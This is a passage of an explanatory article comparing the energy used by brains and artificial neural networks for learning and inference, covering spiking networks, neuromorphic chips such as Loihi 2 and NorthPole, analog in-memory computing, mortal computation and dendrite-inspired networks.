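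A model also goes out of date sooner than a person does, so its training energy is spread over perhaps only a year or two of use, although a developer can build on an old model. *Apertus 1.5* reports that the main stages of updating the earlier Apertus models took 1.1 GWh, compared with 5 GWh originally. According to Epoch AI, the power that the largest training runs draw has increased 2.2-fold a year. If energy use grew at the same rate and the number of users stayed the same, each user's share would grow tenfold in about three years, from 310 watt-hours to about 3 kilowatt-hours.

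People do share what they learn, but slowly. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that speech conveys around ten bits per second. At that rate, reciting the weights of the smaller Olmo 3 model, about 14 gigabytes, would take 350 years. Artificial networks can share what they learn much faster because their weights are stored in a form that a computer can read and copy exactly. This would be true even if each artificial unit were as complicated as a pyramidal neuron, so the advantage isn't evidence about which kind of unit is more efficient.

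### Fewer words, more energy per word

People need far less text than models do. A child who hears 10 million words a year, which is towards the high end of estimates, will have heard 200 million by the age of 20. The smaller Olmo 3 model trained on more than 20,000 times as many. Many people take this as proof that neurons are the better device, but the energy used for learning is a product of two quantities:

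training energy = number of examples × energy per example

| | Words | Joules per word | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, 20 years | 200 million | 63 | 3.5 MWh |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 4.5 trillion | 0.25 | 315 MWh |

The model used about 250 times less energy per word than the brain, but needed so many more words that its total was 90 times higher. The brain's 63 joules per word include the energy it used for seeing, moving, sleeping and everything else, so the difference per word doesn't show that chips are better at learning from a word.

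The number of examples a learner needs depends mainly on the learning method, what the learner starts with, and which examples it gets. A better training method could halve the number of words a model needs without any change to the hardware. The energy per example can change just as much on identical hardware. When Morrison and colleagues trained the larger Olmo 3 model to reason, it practised by writing out solutions to problems, and its attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Generating them took 87% of that stage's energy. The stage used nearly 20 joules per token used to update the weights, compared with about 1 joule in the main training on the same type of processor.

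The word counts are also less comparable than they look. Developers train small models on more text than necessary, because a small model with long training uses less energy per answer than a large one of the same quality. DeepMind's 2022 research on training budgets suggests that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing, or 140 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on over 40 times that many. It also had to cover programming, law and medicine, which few 20-year-olds know in any depth.

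A child learns from much more than words. By a rough estimate from work on animal retinas, each eye sends the brain around 10 million bits a second, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits during the waking hours of 20 years. The model's six trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, are about 10¹⁴ bits, so the person gets about 40 times as much data through one eye as the model gets from text. But most of what reaches the eye is repetitive, and blind children learn to speak well, so sight can't be the whole explanation. Children also choose what to look at, ask questions and get replies suited to what they already know, while a model in its main training gets the same text whatever it has learned so far.

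Learning from few examples is valuable, particularly for a robot in a new building or a doctor facing a rare disease, where a trillion examples don't exist. But the number of examples a learner needs doesn't measure the energy efficiency of its neurons.

### What might make a brain's learning cheap

In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (*Current Biology*, 2026), Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues take as given that brains use orders of magnitude less energy for learning over a lifetime, and look for the causes. By the calculations above, a human body uses about four orders of magnitude less energy in 20 years than training Grok 4 did, but only a little over one order less than training the smaller Olmo 3 model. Their claim also compares one person with one model, without dividing the model's training energy among its users.

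They group the brain's energy-saving principles into architectural constraints, signalling strategies and learning algorithms, with evidence at every level from single cells to cognition. The evidence on neurons suggests that these groups depend on the details of the cell to very different degrees, with architecture depending on them least. A network of simple units can have sparse connections, and a chip can keep each weight beside the circuit that uses it. Among signalling strategies, sending few spikes saves energy even in a point neuron, but using bursts to send a separate message along the same axon depends on more features of the real cell, including its dendrites and short-term changes in its synapses.

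Learning algorithms probably depend most on cell-level detail, since several models of how brains assign credit for errors rely on separate compartments within a neuron. But these models have worked only in simulations, so nobody knows yet how much of the energy the brain saves in learning is due to its complicated neurons.

Toyoizumi and colleagues highlight a principle that does not depend on the details of single cells. The brain's energy use stays remarkably stable whatever the brain is doing, and they suggest that it may save energy during active work by making as much use as possible of background activity at rest. Sleep is a plausible example, since sleeping brains replay recent experiences and strengthen some memories. If this suggestion is right, part of a person's learning runs on power that the brain would use anyway. The processors that updated Olmo 3's weights during its practice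 stage did no such learning in their idle time. They spent about 75% of the time waiting for new attempts, and still drew an average of 130 to 220 watts each.

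## What machines save by copying neurons

If the brain owes its efficiency to features that artificial units lack, machines that copy those features should use less energy. Engineers have tried copying the brain's spikes, analog signals and dendrites, and placing memory beside the circuits that use it. Some of the savings they report were measured on running chips, but many are estimates that multiply the number of operations by an assumed energy per operation.

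### Additions in place of multiplications

In a spiking neural network, units exchange pulses over a series of time steps instead of passing on one number. At each step, a unit updates a stored voltage V:

V(new) = V(old) + Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if input i has just spiked and 0 if it hasn't. When V reaches a threshold, the unit spikes and subtracts the threshold from V. Because sᵢ can only be 0 or 1, the chip never has to multiply. It adds the weight wᵢ when a spike arrives and otherwise does nothing.

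Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the input is 0.6. An ordinary unit multiplies them and gets 0.3. A spiking network that runs for five steps can represent 0.6 by spiking in three of them. The receiving unit adds 0.5 three times, for a total of 1.5, which averages 0.3 over the five steps. *STEP* (2025), a test platform for spiking networks, assumes 4.6 picojoules for a multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) and 0.9 for an addition, so the three additions take 2.7 picojoules instead of 4.6. An input of zero produces no spikes, so it requires no additions.

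Estimates that only count operations can make the energy savings look large. *SNNLP* (2024) counted the operations in networks that detect sentiment and emotion in text. The ordinary networks needed about 15 times as many operations as the spiking ones, and each operation took more energy, so the spiking networks were estimated to be 32 times as energy-efficient.

That estimate used circuits for 32-bit numbers, but ordinary networks can manage with far fewer bits. In a spiking network that runs for five steps, each neuron can send only six different values, from zero to five spikes, which fit in three bits. The fair comparison is therefore with an ordinary network that uses 3-bit signals, whose multiplications take much less energy than 32-bit ones. Each extra bit of precision also roughly doubles the number of steps the spiking network needs, from seven steps to match every value of a 3-bit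 signal to 15 for a 4-bit signal and 31 for a 5-bit signal.

### The energy that operation counts leave out

Spiking networks can avoid multiplications, but this saves little when moving data uses most of the energy. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) pairs each spiking network with an ordinary one that has the same structure and can represent the same number of values, then estimates the energy for both arithmetic and moving data. On its figures, an addition takes 0.054 picojoules, but sending one spike to a neighbouring core of the chip takes 3 picojoules, about 55 times as much. A spike can occur at any moment, so it has to carry an address and be routed through a shared network. A bit in a regular stream of data needs no address and takes 0.25 picojoules.

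A biological spike needs no address because its axon leads only to its own targets. Most chips can't give every unit its own wires.

Memory access also uses energy. A spiking unit has to read and rewrite its voltage at every step, even if no spike arrives. It may also have to fetch the same weight once for every spike, whereas an ordinary chip can fetch a weight once and use it on many parts of an image. *Sustainable AI* (2025), a mathematical survey of spiking networks, includes this reuse in its energy formulas and concludes that spiking networks need few time steps and rare spikes to gain an energy advantage. With memory included, the spiking network in *STEP* used more energy overall than a low-precision ordinary network, although its arithmetic used slightly less.

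The number of time steps alone can determine whether a spiking network saves energy. *To Spike or Not To Spike* (2023) estimated that an ordinary convolution takes 24.1 nanojoules, 1.84 times as much as one step of its spiking version. If both have the same share of zeros, the spiking version uses more energy when it needs two or more steps.

### How rare spikes have to be

Dampfhoffer, Mesquida and colleagues (2022), in *Are SNNs Really More Energy-Efficient Than ANNs?*, calculated how rare spikes must be for a spiking network to use less energy than an ordinary one when memory is included. The limit ranged from 0.15 to 1.38 spikes per synapse for each input, depending on how well the ordinary network's hardware reuses data and skips zeros.

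Yan and colleagues express the threshold as the share of inputs that spike at each step. With one step, the spiking network uses less energy if fewer than about 30% of inputs spike. The threshold falls to about 8% with three steps and 5.7% with five. Over five steps, 5.7% comes to 0.29 spikes per synapse, within Dampfhoffer's range. The threshold also depends on the hardware. Raising or lowering the assumed energy for moving data by half shifts it to between 3.4% and 10.8%.

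They also recorded how often the units in trained networks spiked and used those rates in their energy model. The energy ratios below are therefore estimates, although the accuracies were measured.

| Task | Time steps | Accuracy, spiking | Accuracy, ordinary | Spiking energy ÷ ordinary energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3 | 82.1% | 81.7% | 0.99 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 5 | 91.8% | 92.2% | 1.41 |
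| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 10 | 78.2% | 78.3% | 2.23 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 3 | 89.9% | 90.1% | 1.50 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 15 | 91.6% | 91.7% | 3.76 |

The only energy saving from spiking is 1%, and it requires giving up ten points of accuracy. With 15 steps, a spiking version of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, used 3.8 times as much energy as the non-spiking version. In the language networks, about a third of the inputs spiked at each step. At that rate, sending every bit in a regular stream takes less energy than addressing each spike. The spiking network therefore sends 15 bits where the non-spiking one sends 4, or 3.75 times as many, which is close to the energy ratio.

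Better codes could change this. Instead of counting spikes, a network can send one spike for each non-zero value and encode the value in the spike's timing. With this code, the estimated ratio for small photographs at five steps fell from 1.41 to 0.79. Reducing the energy needed to deliver spikes would help even more. If an addressed spike took no more energy than a bit in a regular stream, spiking would be more energy-efficient in all 12 image-recognition cases that Yan and colleagues examined. At the realistic figure, it is more efficient in one.

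The brain meets the strictest of these conditions. Its neurons fire an average of 0.7 spikes a second, so a person who recognises ten images a second uses about 0.07 spikes per synapse for each image, half of Dampfhoffer's lowest threshold. The network for small photographs used 0.36 spikes per synapse with five steps. Spikes may therefore save energy in a brain but not in most of the spiking networks that engineers have trained.

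A recent theoretical analysis by Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026), *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs*, is more favorable to spiking networks. It compares the energy used by networks of equal capacity on data that arrives over time. Capacity here is the number of regions into which a network can divide its possible inputs, each with its own simple response. Ordinary networks used less energy only in certain ranges of width, depth and sparsity. But the calculation relies on upper limits on the number of regions, and these give a single spiking layer that runs for 100 steps as much capacity as an ordinary network 100 layers deep. When the researchers counted regions in small random networks, the ordinary networks gained regions much faster as they grew wider, even where the theoretical limits were identical. The limits therefore probably overstate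 the capacity of spiking networks relative to ordinary ones.

### Measurements on neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips build some features of neurons into the hardware. Intel's Loihi 2 has 120 cores, each with its own memory and up to 8,192 units. The cores send messages only for non-zero values, and a message can carry a whole number instead of just a spike.

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to the Loihi 2 chip. Each weight in the model's main layers is zero, a fixed constant or its negative, so additions replace most multiplications. The model also carries information forward in a summary of fixed size, instead of processing all the earlier text again for each new word. The researchers compared it with transformers, the usual design for language models, on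 a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for running AI on robots and other devices. They also ran models on an H100, one request at a time. The table gives each model's best result across several text lengths.

| Model and hardware | Writing, millijoules per token | Reading, millijoules per token | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model, 370 million parameters, Loihi 2 | 405 | 3.7 | 40 |
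| Llama-style transformer, 400 million, Jetson | 719 | 6.8 | Not tested (trained on Italian) |
| Qwen transformer, 500 million, Jetson | 785 | 4.4 | 51 |
| Adapted model, 370 million, H100 | 9,800 | 0.9 | 40 |
| Transformer, 370 million, H100 | 5,500 | 3.8 | 41 |

When generating text, Loihi 2 used about half as much energy per token as the Jetson. But the Qwen model scored 11 points higher on accuracy. The Jetson models also used 16-bit numbers, and lower precision would probably have reduced their energy use. The Loihi 2 figures are partly extrapolated, because the researchers had built only one of the model's repeating blocks on the chip.

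Multiplying energy per token by speed gives a power draw of 17 watts for Loihi 2, at 41.5 tokens a second, and 11 watts for the Llama-style model on the Jetson, at about 15 tokens a second. Loihi 2 drew more power but used less energy per token because it finished each one sooner. Its weights are already in the cores, so no time is spent loading them.

This advantage shrinks or disappears when a processor can use each fetched weight many times. An H100 processes many tokens at once when given a long input, and on this task it used a quarter as much energy per token as Loihi 2 running the same model. Batching, which means processing several requests together, has the same effect when a model generates text. Qwen 3 32B has 86 times as many parameters as the adapted model, but it used 151 millijoules per token on a fully loaded B200.

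Loihi 2 does best on small streams of data that need an immediate response. In *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity*, Pierro, Abreu and colleagues (2025) removed most of the connections from a network that cleans background noise out of speech. On Loihi 2, the network used 149 times less energy than a densely connected network on a Jetson and responded 42 times faster. The researchers, most of whom work at Intel, compared networks of matching accuracy, but the Jetson ran its network with 32-bit numbers. When the Jetson could process the sound in chunks, at the rate of live audio, Loihi 2's advantage was only about threefold.

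According to *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025), when the Jetson processed recordings of spoken digits one at a time, it spent most of its time starting up tiny calculations. Processing them in batches cut the energy used per recording by a factor of up to 20. The single-recording figure is the right one for a hearing aid, which can't wait for a batch, but a company working through an archive can use batches.

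System boundaries also tend to favour the neuromorphic chip:

- In *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025), the Loihi 2 figure covers only the chip, while the Jetson figure covers the whole system around its graphics processor, because its sensors can't separate them.
- In *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025), Loihi 2 held one recording in its memory and processed it repeatedly, which leaves out the energy of bringing in new data.
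- In *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026), Loihi 2 used much less energy than a graphics processor to describe images with as few features as possible, but the figures exclude idle power, and the graphics processor was faster.

IBM's NorthPole chip copies less of the neuron and has produced some of the strongest results. It doesn't use spikes, and its cores do ordinary low-precision arithmetic, but they keep all the network's weights in memory beside the circuits that use them. Modha and colleagues (2023), in *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, found that NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as an Nvidia processor made with similar technology. Both chips ran the same image-recognition network, ResNet-50, which IBM had retrained to run at low precision while trying to keep its accuracy.

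This design limits each NorthPole chip to about 200 megabytes of memory, so in 2024 IBM spread a language model with 3 billion parameters over 16 chips. They produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token. IBM reported that this was 73 times as efficient as the fastest-responding graphics processor it tested. But NorthPole used 0.008 joules per token for each billion parameters, while Qwen 3 32B on a fully loaded B200 graphics processor used 0.005. NorthPole's large advantage therefore applies to quick responses for few users. The B200's lower figure doesn't show that its design is better, because it also benefits from newer manufacturing.

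### When analog circuits use less energy

The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar explained in *Analog Versus Digital* (1998) why neither kind of circuit is always more efficient. An analog circuit can use physics directly. Two currents that meet on a wire add up without any transistors, whereas a digital adder needs many transistors for every bit. But noise limits analog precision. Each extra bit of precision takes about four times the energy in an analog circuit, just as it takes four times as many synapses in a neuron. A digital circuit needs only a few more transistors for each bit, and the energy of a digital multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

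Suppose, with invented figures, that an analog multiplication at b bits takes 4^(b−1) units of energy and a digital one takes 16b². At 4 bits, the analog circuit uses 64 units and the digital one 256, but at 8 bits the analog circuit uses 16,384 and the digital one 1,024. Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient design mixes the two, spreading information over many wires of modest precision and regularly restoring the signals to clean levels. Neurons seem to do something similar when they add up thousands of unreliable inputs and convert the total into all-or-nothing spikes.

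Analog in-memory chips apply this idea to artificial networks. They store each weight as the conductance of a tiny device where a row wire crosses a column wire. A voltage on the row drives a current through the device equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from all the rows add up in the column. An array of 256 rows and 256 columns therefore performs 65,536 MACs at once, without fetching any weights.

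The rest of the chip is usually digital, so the chip has to convert each column's current back into a number. If each conversion takes 2 picojoules and the chip feeds in 4-bit inputs one bit at a time, each column needs four conversions, which take 8 picojoules. That is about 0.03 picojoules for each MAC in a column with 256 rows. Nvidia's R200, a digital chip, uses about 0.08 picojoules for a whole 4-bit MAC at its peak. With only 64 rows, the conversions alone would take 0.125 picojoules per MAC, more than the R200 uses for the whole MAC.

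Olin-Ammentorp argues that these conversions and the falling energy use of low-precision digital arithmetic have reduced analog's potential savings. He thinks analog arithmetic can succeed only if signals stay analog throughout, or if designers find ways to convert them using less energy, for example by encoding values in the timing of pulses.

Chip measurements support this caution. Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM reported in 2023 that an analog chip with 35 million memory devices sustained up to 12.4 TOPS/W. The R200's peak efficiency is about twice that, although the R200 benefits from much newer manufacturing. IBM's chip matched the accuracy of ordinary software on the small task of spotting spoken keywords, and came close on a much larger speech-transcription network spread over five chips. NeuRRAM, an analog chip that Wan and colleagues described in 2022, classified 85.7% of CIFAR-10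 photographs correctly, about as many as software with 4-bit weights. These chips show that analog arithmetic can be accurate enough for some networks, but they don't yet show that it uses less energy than the best digital chips.

### Mortal computation

No two analog devices are exactly alike, and their conductances can drift over time. Engineers usually spend energy and effort making them behave alike. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) that a network could instead learn on its own imperfect hardware and adjust its weights to suit that hardware's quirks. The devices could then be cheap to make and run on very little power. But the weights would be useless on any other chip, so the knowledge would be lost when the hardware died, which is why Hinton called this mortal computation.

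Backpropagation is a poor fit for such a machine because it needs an accurate description of every calculation that produces the output. Hinton's alternative uses two forward passes, one with real data and one with false data. Each layer adjusts its own weights so that its activity rises for real data and falls for false data. On the small problems Hinton tried, this method was somewhat slower than backpropagation and generalised slightly less well.

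The energy used for learning is a more serious obstacle. Unlike copies of a digital model, each mortal device would have to learn for itself. A device that saved 100 watts continuously for five years would save 4.4 megawatt-hours. Training the smaller Olmo 3 model took 315 megawatt-hours, about 70 times as much. To save energy overall, mortal hardware would therefore have to use less energy than today's machines to run and far less to learn.

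A mortal network could learn from an existing one by imitating its answers, which Hinton compares to a student learning from a teacher. This transfers much less information than copying the weights. By 2023, Hinton was arguing in lectures that digital computation might be the better form of intelligence despite its energy use, because many copies of a model can learn from different data and share what they learn by exchanging weights. Nobody has yet shown that a mortal computer can run a large language model.

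### Do artificial dendrites save energy?

Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi gave artificial networks a structure like that of dendrites in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2025). Each unit follows the two-layer formula that Poirazi helped develop for real neurons, and each of its branches receives only a few of the inputs. On five sets of small images, these networks matched or beat ordinary ones while using far fewer adjustable parameters. They were also less prone to overfitting, or memorising the training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones.

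Giving each unit a few branches with limited inputs can reduce a layer's parameters, but fewer parameters do not automatically mean less energy. An ordinary layer of 64 units that reads a 784-pixel image has 784 × 64 = 50,176 weights. If each unit instead has eight branches with 16 inputs each, the layer has 8,192 weights from pixels to branches and 512 from branches to cell bodies, for a total of 8,704, which is nearly six times fewer.

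But graphics processors work best on complete grids of numbers. The simplest way to program the branched layer is to store a full grid between the 784 pixels and the 512 branches and set the missing weights to zero. That grid has 401,408 entries, and a second grid from branches to cell bodies has 32,768. If the processor multiplies every entry, it does nearly nine times as many MACs as it would for the ordinary layer. A chip that skips zeros can avoid the extra MACs, but it may have to store the position of each weight. Identifying one of 784 pixels takes 10 bits, more than an 8-bit weight takes.

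Chavlis and Poirazi compared accuracy and parameter counts but did not measure energy use on a chip. Their results make dendrites a promising way to shrink networks for hardware designed around sparse connections. The results are weak evidence about large language models, because a design that helps on small images may lose its advantage when ordinary networks have more data and better-suited layers.

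### Copying principles without copying parts

The brain-like features that have proved useful at large scale are those that least require an artificial unit to resemble a neuron. AI chips now do much of their arithmetic at low precision, about as coarse as the estimated differences in synapse size, although engineers adopted it mainly to save energy and memory. Chips such as NorthPole, which keep weights close to where the arithmetic is done, have shown large measured energy savings, at least when few requests arrive at once.

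Large models have also adopted a form of sparse activity. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China released in 2024, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It switches off whole blocks of weights, which suits a graphics processor much better than switching off scattered units. This saves less memory traffic when many users share a machine, because their tokens need different blocks. Spikes, analog arithmetic and artificial dendrites have not yet saved energy in widely used large models.

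Borghi, Nieus and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-like hardware, do we need it?*, conclude that faithfully imitating biological parts is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large gain in performance. They point out that grids of memory devices can make networks more efficient even though they have little resemblance to real neurons and synapses. Critics of brain-inspired engineering compare it to gluing feathers to an aeroplane's wings. Olin-Ammentorp accepts part of the criticism, and thinks researchers should put less effort into making MACs more efficient, which industry is already doing, and more into dense, cheap memory and learning during use.

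Principles taken from the brain need suitable hardware to save much energy. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, recommend sparse activity, event-based communication, and powering down circuits that a task doesn't need. They acknowledge that event-based communication and sparse computation would bring little benefit on today's AI processors. Zador and colleagues add that chips like Loihi 2 need algorithms written for events from the start, not dense models with connections removed afterwards. Their long-term goal is a machine that matches today's large computing clusters on less than a kilowatt. They expect it to need sparse computation, memory beside the processor and chips stacked in three dimensions, but none of these requires a unit that behaves like a pyramidal cell.
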